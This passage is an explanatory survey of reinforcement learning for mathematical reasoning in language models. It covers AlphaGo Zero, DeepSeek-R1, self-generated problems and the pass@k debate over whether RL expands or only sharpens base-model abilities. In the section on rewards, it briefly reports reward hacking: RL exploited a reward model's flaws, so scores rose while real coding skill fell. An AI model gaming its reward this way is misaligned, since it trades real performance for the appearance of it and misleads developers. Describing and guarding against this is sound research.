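AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on the rules of Go, though DeepMind (2017) describes it as "its own teacher". The team gave it the legal moves in every position, a way to score finished games, and the fact that a rotated or reflected board is equivalent to the original.

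Self-play also removes the need for a program to be competent before RL begins. Two copies of the same program are evenly matched, so each wins about half of its games even if both play random moves, and RL has successes to reward from the first game. As the program improves, so does its opponent. The difficulty of a mathematical problem doesn't adjust to the model, so a model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no useful signal from an answer check.

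Every game of Go also starts from an empty board, whereas AlphaProof needed millions of separate statements to practise on. The number of possible moves differs even more. A Go player can place a stone on one of at most 361 points or pass. Silver and colleagues estimate that a typical game has about 250 legal moves per position and lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 10^360 possible games. A solution of 1,000 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, is one of 10^5,000 possible texts. Nearly all of those are nonsense, and a model starting from random parameters would have to find one of the rare exceptions before it could earn any reward. Pretraining on human text removes most of this difficulty.

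DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaGo's method to written reasoning. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the researchers divided solutions into parts, searched over possible continuations and trained the model on what the search found. They had to limit the number of continuations at each point, and the search could then get stuck on a poor line of reasoning. Training a value model to judge unfinished solutions was also hard. Search could improve a model's answers with a value model trained in advance, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model. AlphaProof did keep improving this way in Lean, which rejects invalid steps immediately.

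### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek had more success with a simpler method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning (RL) directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. They left out supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because they suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover.

On the AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Part of the improvement came from doubling the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both accuracy and response length jumped.

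The model also began to check its work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. In one response, while solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x, an intermediate version squared both sides twice, then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

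Nobody had fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base to reconsider its own reasoning, but its training data probably included examples of people doing so. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning (RL). The model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a large amount of mathematics and code. According to the DeepSeek-R1 supplement, this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. RL also relied on problems written by people, including 26,000 questions from mathematics exams and competitions, each with a reference answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct.

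DeepSeek-R1-Zero relied much more on human data than AlphaGo Zero did. It skipped human demonstrations only between pretraining and RL, whereas AlphaGo Zero used no human games at any stage.

The pretraining data may also have contained some distillation. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately add model-written text, but that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. To rule out reasoning learned from those answers, the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After RL, it still performed much better than its standard fine-tuned version.

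The base model's training data may also have included the test questions. The researchers removed about six million mathematical texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with test questions or solutions, but this method misses paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad (CNMO), which is a safer test because it took place after the pretraining data ended in July 2024.

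### What the cold start changed

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single solution. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, from the same base model, but added a short round of SFT before RL, called a cold start. In the supplement, DeepSeek describes the motivation as "primarily product-driven".

The solutions used as cold-start demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learned by RL. The researchers collected several thousand problems, had the model write several solutions to each, and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model used their versions as examples for rewriting the rest, and people then checked the results.

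After the cold start, DeepSeek-R1 went through a first round of RL, a second round of SFT and a final round of RL. The second round of SFT used about 800,000 examples, of which 395,000 were mathematical. For the reasoning examples, Guo and colleagues sampled solutions from the model produced by the first round of RL and kept the correct ones. They tested the model after each stage.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
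|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 after the cold start | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% |
| After the first RL | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| After the second SFT | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| After the final RL | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% |

These results give little evidence that the cold start made the finished DeepSeek-R1 better at mathematics. After the cold start and the first stage of RL, the model still scored below DeepSeek-R1-Zero on both the AIME and the CNMO. The finished model scored 1.9 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the AIME and 9.3 points lower on the CNMO.

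The table doesn't show that the cold start did harm either, because the two models' RL training differed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for about 101,000 GPU-hours and DeepSeek-R1 for 41,000. In its first RL stage, DeepSeek-R1 could write at most 32,768 tokens and received an additional reward for keeping to one language.

The cold start may have greatly reduced the amount of RL needed. A few thousand demonstrations raised the share of AIME problems the model solved from 15.6% to 59.0%. But those demonstrations existed only because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already been trained for 101,000 GPU-hours. The improvement is evidence for distillation, and it doesn't show what solutions written by mathematicians would have achieved.

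The benefit for readability is much clearer. The score for following instructions rose by 25 points with the cold start and barely changed in the first RL stage. The cold start also led DeepSeek-R1 to write "I" more often, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. According to the supplement, this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The cold start alone didn't stop the language mixing. In an experiment with a smaller model trained on the same cold-start data, solutions drifted back towards mixed languages during RL. The researchers prevented this with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. For an English question, a 100-word solution with 90 English words would earn an extra 0.9. With this reward, the smaller model's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, and its coding became slightly worse.

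Guo and colleagues go further and argue that human demonstrations can limit a model. Human solutions often leave out reflection and checking, and a model that copies them may learn to do the same. The argument is plausible, but the comparison between these two models can't test it, since neither was fine-tuned on human solutions before its first RL. A direct test would be to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on mathematicians' solutions and then train it with the same RL as DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

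### Smaller models gain more from demonstrations

RL without demonstrations worked less well on a smaller model. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, with more than 10,000 steps of RL, and the resulting model solved 47.0% of the AIME 2024 problems. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples without RL, it solved 72.6%.

*Reasoning Curriculum* compares RL after a cold start with the same RL stage alone. The cold start used 10,000 correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems from NuminaMath. The RL stage used a mixture of mathematics, science, coding and other tasks.

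| Model and test | RL alone | Cold start, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average of all tests | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 26.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of all tests | 41.9% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 7.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 55.6% | 69.6% |

The cold start helped both models, and Llama's largest mathematical gain was on the easier competition problems in MATH-500. The researchers started the Llama runs from a model that its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, because the base model didn't follow them reliably enough for its answers to be extracted. According to the paper, strong reasoning systems "almost always begin with some cold-start supervision". But the demonstrations came from a much stronger model, as they did for the 32-billion-parameter model.

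### Models that write their own problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero still practised on problems that people had written. In 2025, two groups of researchers tried to remove those as well.

In Absolute Zero, a method from Zhao and colleagues, one model alternates between setting and solving small puzzles about Python programs. In some puzzles, the model writes a program and an input, Python runs the program, and the model must then predict the output without running the program itself. In others, the model must find a missing input or the program. The method needs no human answer key because Python supplies the answers.

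The model also earns a reward for setting tasks of suitable difficulty. The reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that solve the task, except that a task it never solves earns nothing. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, one solved in four earns 0.5, and one solved in all eight earns zero. Tasks that the model can only just solve serve the same purpose as an evenly matched opponent in Go.

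Zhao and colleagues reported that a seven-billion-parameter coding model improved by about 15 percentage points on a set of mathematical tests after further training on programs alone. Some of that gain may have come from learning to answer questions properly, since base models often score below their ability before such training. The model had also learned from human code and text in pretraining.

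R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues, stays closer to mathematics. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes problems, and another, the solver, answers each of them several times. Since nobody knows the correct answer, the solver's most common answer becomes the answer key. If a share a of the attempts agree with it, the challenger's basic reward is

1 − 2|a − ½|.

This is highest when half of the attempts agree, which suggests that the problem is hard for the solver but not hopeless.

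On the AIME counting problem, Qwen3-4B-Base gave 168 in six of its 16 attempts and never gave the correct 117. If a challenger had written this problem, the challenger's reward would have been 1 − 2|0.375 − 0.5| = 0.75, and the answer key would have been 168. Training would then have made the mistake more frequent. Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct answer keys fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the problems became harder. The solver still improved on mathematical tests, by about 6.5 points for Qwen3-4B-Base. Noisy answer keys can evidently help for a few rounds, but their falling accuracy makes it doubtful that the process could continue for long without outside correction.

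R-Few, a December 2025 follow-up to R-Zero, reintroduced a little human data by showing the challenger a small number of human examples and mixing some into the solver's training. This raised mathematical scores by about three points over R-Zero for an eight-billion-parameter model.

By 2026, developers such as the K2-Horizon team were using artificial problems on a far larger scale, usually alongside human-written ones. A program can produce any number of problems with reliable answers, but only of the kinds it was written to produce. Using a model to generate the problems allows new kinds, but the answers then have to come from another source.

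### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard RL textbook, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that new AI agents will "acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". Experience here means data that an agent produces itself by acting and observing what happens. Silver and Sutton credit human data with making language models general enough to write poetry and solve physics problems, but they expect its contribution to run out.

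Their argument is partly about the supply of human data. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes them as writing that what models can learn from people's work in fields such as mathematics "is rapidly approaching a limit". If models have already learned from most of the good human mathematics, more of the same kind adds little, while an agent with a proof checker can keep producing new proofs.

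They also argue that human data limits what a model can achieve, because it can't contain a theorem that nobody has found. It may also pass on mistaken ways of thinking. They suggest that a model trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. To replace those ideas, it would have needed to make predictions, test them against the world and learn from the results.

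The claim that human data imposes a ceiling is convincing for a model that only imitates, although filtering and pooling the data can raise such a model above the individual experts it learned from. The claim is much weaker for a model that imitates first and then uses RL. AlphaGo Master started from human games and beat every professional it met in its online series. The essay's own mathematical example, AlphaProof, learned from human proofs throughout its training and practised on translations of human problems. Its results are good evidence for learning from experience, but they don't show that human data limited the system.

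In the essay *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argues that animals don't start from nothing. He was replying to Sutton, who often points to animals because they learn from experience without a library of human text. Karpathy notes that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already prepared its brain. He sees pretraining on human text as a crude but practical substitute for that preparation, and says AlphaGo Zero needed no substitute only because Go is so simple and closed. The experiments in mathematics support Karpathy on this point, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Absolute Zero and R-Zero all began with pretrained models.

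Another difficulty is that RL needs a reliable reward. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek graded mathematics with fixed rules because RL can exploit flaws in a reward model. When they used a reward model to score helpfulness, the scores kept rising while the trained model got worse at competitive programming. They therefore used reward models in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of DeepSeek-R1's final RL stage. For tasks without a reliable reward, they returned to human annotation and SFT.

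Silver and Sutton want the reward to come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks, rather than a person's opinion of an answer. Lean provides something close to this for proofs by checking whether they are correct. But it doesn't measure whether a theorem is deep or trivial, so an agent that chose its own problems would also need a way to judge which theorems are worth proving.

Scale supplies human data to AI developers, so it has an obvious interest in the outcome. Even so, in its response to the essay, Scale accepts that AI is shifting towards agents that learn for themselves, and it sees both opportunities and challenges in that shift.

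Silver has since left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue the idea. The company's stated goal is a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. AlphaGo Zero did something similar in Go, where the rules determine who wins.

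## Whether reinforcement learning finds solutions the base model could not

AlphaGo Zero found strong moves without training on human games. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) can do anything comparable for a language model, which starts from a large amount of human text. Some argue that RL only improves abilities the model already has, so pretraining and the expert data would limit what the finished model can solve. Others argue that RL can teach the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, in which case expert data gives it a start without limiting what it can eventually solve.

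Most of the evidence comes from comparing pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after RL. If the RL model solves more problems with one attempt but the base model solves as many with 256, RL has probably made existing solutions more reliable. If the RL model still solves more as k increases, it may have learned something new.

### Base models catch up with more attempts

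Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B against versions that another team had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Both versions of each model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On six sets of math problems, the RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a set of problems from the Minerva project, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

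A comparison of individual problems supported the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at intervals on 821 others from the same collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
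| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, and most of the decline at 256 attempts came later. The model went through its training set about 29 times, at 128 problems per step, so the set's small size may explain part of the decline. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results to GRPO. On MATH-500, an easier test, all six RL models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, but the base model already solved 96.2% of the problems.

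*DeepSeekMath* had already reported a similar pattern in 2024. In its experiment, RL improved a model's majority-vote accuracy but not its pass@k, although the experiment covered only one fine-tuned model and two benchmarks.

Yue and colleagues also measured the base model's perplexity on the RL model's solutions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is low when a model gives a text high probability. For two AIME problems, the RL solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's most typical solutions. This supports sharpening, but two problems are a very small sample.

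Distillation had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, stayed well above its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k. Yue and colleagues conclude that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns that a small model lacks. The experiment doesn't show how the teacher acquired them. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with RL, but its much larger base model may already have had these patterns. The experiment also didn't include solutions written by people.

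### Gains from random rewards

If RL mostly brings out what a model can already do, even a bad reward might help. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the correct answer.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's clipping rule. With a clipping range of 20%, a token with probability 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. A token with probability 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08. Likely tokens can therefore gain more probability, and random updates can strengthen the model's existing tendencies.

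One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math is writing code as part of its reasoning, which is correlated with higher accuracy. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, code appeared in about 65% of the base model's solutions and in more than 90% after training with spurious rewards.

Critics suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that the model could complete 54.6% of these problems when given the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such rewards makes the model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning.

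*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested for contamination with freshly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, and they took the model beyond what the base model could do. Accounting for contamination therefore removes some of the evidence for sharpening and adds a little for expansion, though only in long calculations.

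Memorisation can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training that used strings of random tokens in place of questions and coin tosses to decide the rewards. The prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematical problem and show the reasoning. One OLMo-2 model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since the training contained neither mathematical problems nor information about correctness, the models must have had most of the ability already.

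The causes remain in dispute. *Checking the Checkers* describes an argument that the clipping effect is too small to account for the gains, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that, without any training, a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a claim of better reasoning should at least require the RL model to beat its base model with a good standard prompt.

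### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues looked for the token choices that make an RL model better than its base model. They applied the joint writing method from the AIME counting example to 120 AIME problems. Using the RL model's token at about 4% of positions gave the base model most of the benefit of RL.

| How the model wrote its solutions | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.00% |
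| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| As above, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two models differ | 14.74% |
| Base model, with the RL model's choice wherever they differ | 18.44% |
| RL model alone | 19.32% |

The tokens borrowed from the RL model recovered 8.44 of the 9.32 points that RL had added, or 90.5%. The opening word "Alright", the RL model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. The base model wrote the other 96% of each solution, so it evidently could already do much of the necessary mathematics.

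The 4% figure can understate the RL model's contribution. The joint solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so the RL model supplied about 250 tokens in each, and every one affected the text after it. In a sample of successful solutions, about three quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording, and only 2.6% involved openings and words such as "Wait", which can signal a change of approach.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly. They sampled the base model's solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so that a solution twice as probable as another became 16 times as likely to appear. On MATH-500, this recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL for three models. On the AIME, it brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling, though it also left more solutions unfinished at the length limit. RL therefore does more than favour solutions that were already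 probable, because its rewards distinguish probable steps that lead to correct answers from those that don't.

The joint method also did well with many attempts, solving 67.5% of the problems at k = 256, while the base and RL models each solved about 61%. Its advantage over the RL model was statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the interval for its advantage over the base model just included zero. One possible explanation is that RL teaches useful choices but also reduces variety. In 16 attempts at a problem, the RL model wrote an average of 3.2 different openings, compared with 15.6 for the base model. A low pass@256 after RL therefore doesn't mean the model learned nothing useful.

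### The 29 newly solved problems

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model had failed them when it always picked its most probable token. When it sampled instead, it solved 23.5% of them with one attempt, 78% with eight and all 29 within 64.

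These are school word problems, and the base model solved nearly a quarter of them on a typical attempt. The result clearly shows sharpening, but the problems were too easy to test whether RL can teach a model to solve problems it previously could not.

In a related model, Du and colleagues found that much of the early gain from RL came from formatting. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when an answer counted only inside the required tags, but much less when the grader ignored the tags. They reproduced the early gain without RL by strengthening a few of the base model's internal features, mostly related to layout and step breaks. Another 2,000 steps of RL did improve the mathematics: accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when format was ignored.

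### Longer training on more varied tasks

Supporters of expansion most often cite *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 RL steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. Like DeepSeek-R1's developers, they used a drift penalty and periodically replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model.

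The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of k, and it solved some kinds of logic puzzle that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. In mathematics the results were closer to those of Yue and colleagues. On several benchmarks pass@1 rose but pass@128 stayed level or fell, mainly where pass@128 was already high.

ProRL gives better evidence on unfamiliar puzzles than on competition mathematics that reinforcement learning (RL) finds solutions the starting model could not. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment shows what long RL adds after distillation rather than directly after pretraining.

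### Combining skills

A mathematical proof can be new even if every step in it is familiar. To study this kind of novelty, Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up functions that change strings of letters, then used RL to train it on problems that apply one function to the result of another (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025). The model learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer chains. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same combined problems did not teach it to do this.

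For example, suppose f reverses a string and g doubles its last letter. A model may correctly compute that f("abc") is "cba" and g("abc") is "abcc", but not that g(f("abc")) is "cbaa". RL would then train it to use the result of one operation as the input to the next.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result from RL on chains of three to five calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL helped greatly if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two calculations. It did not help if fine-tuning had covered only separate calculations, even though the model could do each one. A lack of successful attempts could explain the failure. In this setting, RL helped only if the model had first been trained on a few demonstrations of how to combine skills.

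*OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on two mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that required both. The models' accuracy on each skill often exceeded 69%, but they usually failed the combined problems, so RL on separate skills doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them. On problems that needed a different strategy from the one used in training, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

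The game Countdown gives a more favourable example. The player must combine given numbers to reach a target, as in 3 × 7 + 5 = 26. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models could solve problems with more numbers than in their training and with tree shapes absent from it, although they remained weak on some lopsided shapes.

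A model can improve on long chains of problems by solving each part more reliably. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematical problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. After RL on pairs, a four-billion-parameter model solved 69.4% of chains of three, compared with 40.3% after RL on ordinary problems. If the three parts are independent and equally hard, these figures correspond to 88.5% and 73.9% accuracy on each part. This moderate improvement in reliability would account for the whole gain, even if the model learned nothing new about combining problems.

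### RL with a few solutions from a teacher

The combination results suggest that a small amount of outside help could make RL more productive. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models of seven or eight billion parameters, using rounds of training that each had three stages.

1. The model made 256 attempts at every training problem, and the researchers sorted the problems by how soon it succeeded.
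2. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the model solved rarely or not at all, and the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model on them.
3. The model practised with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

After three such rounds, average pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 was 9.8 points higher than before training. Ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, where the starting model solved 73.6% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each. Ordinary RL reduced this to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%.

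Cai and colleagues also counted 538 cases in which a starting model failed a problem in all 256 attempts. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 problems they had previously solved.

These counts are somewhat uncertain because they don't fully agree with the paper's scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the paper counts 86. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12.2% of the AIME 2025 problems with 256 attempts at each. Zhang and colleagues measured 68.3% for the Qwen3-8B base model on four years of AIME problems with the same number of attempts. The prompt or length limit in Cai and colleagues' newer test may have lowered the models' scores, and training may have partly corrected for this.

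The design also leaves open how much RL itself contributed, because Cai and colleagues don't report a model that received the teacher's solutions without RL. The teacher could have supplied a missing idea that RL then made reliable, which is close to the claim about expert data. An increase in pass@256 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that RL discovered anything. Mathematicians could write a few dozen solutions quickly, so the same experiment with human solutions would be practical.

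### Agents that search for information

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and act on the results. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions that it could answer by searching a small set of paragraphs. Some test questions required two searches in sequence. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who directed the film.

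They measured success with k attempts and up to T rounds of search per attempt. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds, the models solved the following numbers of problems out of 100.

| Type of problem | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the sequential questions, the RL model scored slightly lower than the starting model with one attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but four points higher with 64 attempts. This is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. However, the four-point lead consists of five questions gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

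The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing. RL solved nine sequential questions that SFT missed, and SFT solved only one that RL missed. Both used the same 200 questions, but SFT used expert searches that Zhai and colleagues constructed from human annotations. In 64 attempts at a question, the SFT model produced an average of 14.7 different search sequences, compared with 40.1 for the starting model and 45.5 for the RL model. In this experiment, imitating a small number of expert examples made the model's searches less varied.

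Zhai and colleagues say that RL expanded the model's capability, but they explain the result as a reweighting of strategies the starting model already had. Both can be true if the starting model used a strategy so rarely that it never led to a correct answer in 64 attempts. Whether RL then added a new ability depends on whether we take a pass@64 of zero to mean that the starting model could not solve the problem.

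### What a high pass@k can hide

A correct answer isn't always the result of correct reasoning. Someone guessing blindly on an AIME problem has a 23% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 256 guesses, and a 64% chance in 1,024. More attempts also give models more chances to reach the right answer by luck, although they don't guess blindly.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On a version of the AIME 2024 without easily guessed answers, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the RL model for four of six. Luck therefore can't explain most of the overlap in the problems the two models solved, although the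 AIME figures cover very few problems.

Their standard of soundness may also have been lenient. One solution they print as an example of correct reasoning is about a town of 900 people and four kinds of possession. The residents own 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2,024 things, but the model wrote 1,924. It then added 437 and 468 and got 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled, so the model reached the correct answer of 73. Its method was right, but Lean would have rejected the calculation.

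Failure is just as hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues calculate that a model that fails a problem in 256 independent attempts could still have a success rate as high as 1.16% on it, at the 95% confidence level. Some of the newly solved problems in the curriculum experiment may therefore have been solvable before. Similarly, in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, the model may still be able to solve some of the four AIME problems it seemed unable to solve after RL, only less often.

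The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so one problem changes that year's score by 3.3 percentage points. Even over 120 problems, Zhang and colleagues saw the base model's pass@1 vary from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. Small differences between two curves therefore mean little without repeated tests.

The sampling method also affects the result. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If the right next step begins with a token outside that set, the model can't produce it in any number of attempts. Without such a cut-off, a language model gives every token some probability, so it would eventually write any finite proof, and RL could never expand what is possible in principle. A useful comparison therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

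### When reliability becomes reach

When attempts are limited, RL can make a long proof reachable just by making each step more reliable. Suppose one wrong step ruins a proof, and RL raises a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 98%. The table assumes that steps are independent and that there is only one route to the proof.

| Steps in the proof | One attempt at 90% per step | 256 attempts at 90% per step | One attempt at 98% per step | 256 attempts at 98% per step |
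|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | about 100% | 82% | about 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 73% | 36% | about 100% |
| 200 | 0.00000007% | 0.00002% | 1.8% | 99% |

A researcher would report sharpening on the ten-step proof, where the base model catches up completely, but a new ability on the 200-step proof, where the base model would need about 1.4 billion attempts on average. The change in the model is the same in both cases, so tests on short or easy problems will tend to support the sharpening view even if RL makes much longer proofs practical.

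The model would have to learn this reliability on shorter proofs with similar steps, much as the model in Prakash and Buvanesh's star experiments learned from smaller stars.

Reliability doesn't help much when the model lacks an essential idea. Suppose one of the 200 steps needs an unusual construction that the model tries once in a million attempts, and practice on other proofs doesn't change that rate. Even with 98% reliability on each of the other steps, the whole proof succeeds only about once in 56 million attempts. One demonstration of the construction could then help more than a lot of RL on familiar steps. Without a demonstration, RL would have to find the idea through easier problems, a search over many alternatives, or luck.

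### How far the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways that affect the outcome.

| Experiment | Starting model | RL training | Result with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 450 steps on 2,000 problems | Base model ahead by 5.2 points at k = 256 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 460 steps on about 17,000 problems | Level at k = 256 |
| *ProRL* | 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model | More than 2,000 steps on varied tasks | RL ahead on some puzzles, often level or behind in mathematics |
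| Cai and colleagues | Five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters | Three rounds with teacher solutions | Trained models ahead by 9.8 points on average at k = 256 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1,000 steps on 200 search questions | RL ahead by 4 points at k = 64 on sequential searches |

Longer training alone doesn't explain the differences, since pass@256 fell as training continued in the experiment by Yue and colleagues. ProRL's training was longer but also more varied, and it included a penalty to control drift from the starting model. The penalty alone is unlikely to explain them either, since Yue and colleagues found that adding a small one greatly reduced pass@128.

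Task difficulty probably matters more. If a base model already solves 96% of a test in 256 attempts, only the remaining 4% of problems can show expansion. The clearest gains at large k came from unfamiliar puzzles, where the starting model failed, and from training that included outside solutions. This also explains why the same project could show expansion in puzzles and sharpening in much of mathematics.

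Most of the measurements are therefore compatible, but the broad conclusions that some researchers draw from them are not. Yue and colleagues write that the base model bounds the reasoning of models trained with current RL methods, which is too general if RL can teach new combinations or make long proofs reachable. Treating every problem solved for the first time as a discovery is equally premature. Researchers still disagree about whether a model that knows the separate skills also needs demonstrations of how to combine them. *Select and Improve* found that it does, but Yuan and colleagues did not find this.

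These comparisons also tested no model larger than 32 billion parameters, and most of the models had eight billion or fewer. Yue and colleagues leave open whether RL on a larger scale would overtake the base model. AlphaProof provides some evidence that it can, at least with a proof checker and tree search. After a million steps of RL, its network solved more past Olympiad problems with a short search than earlier versions could with a far longer one. Lean checked every proof, so the result does not include correct answers reached by luck.

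## How the content, amount and timing of the seed affect the final result

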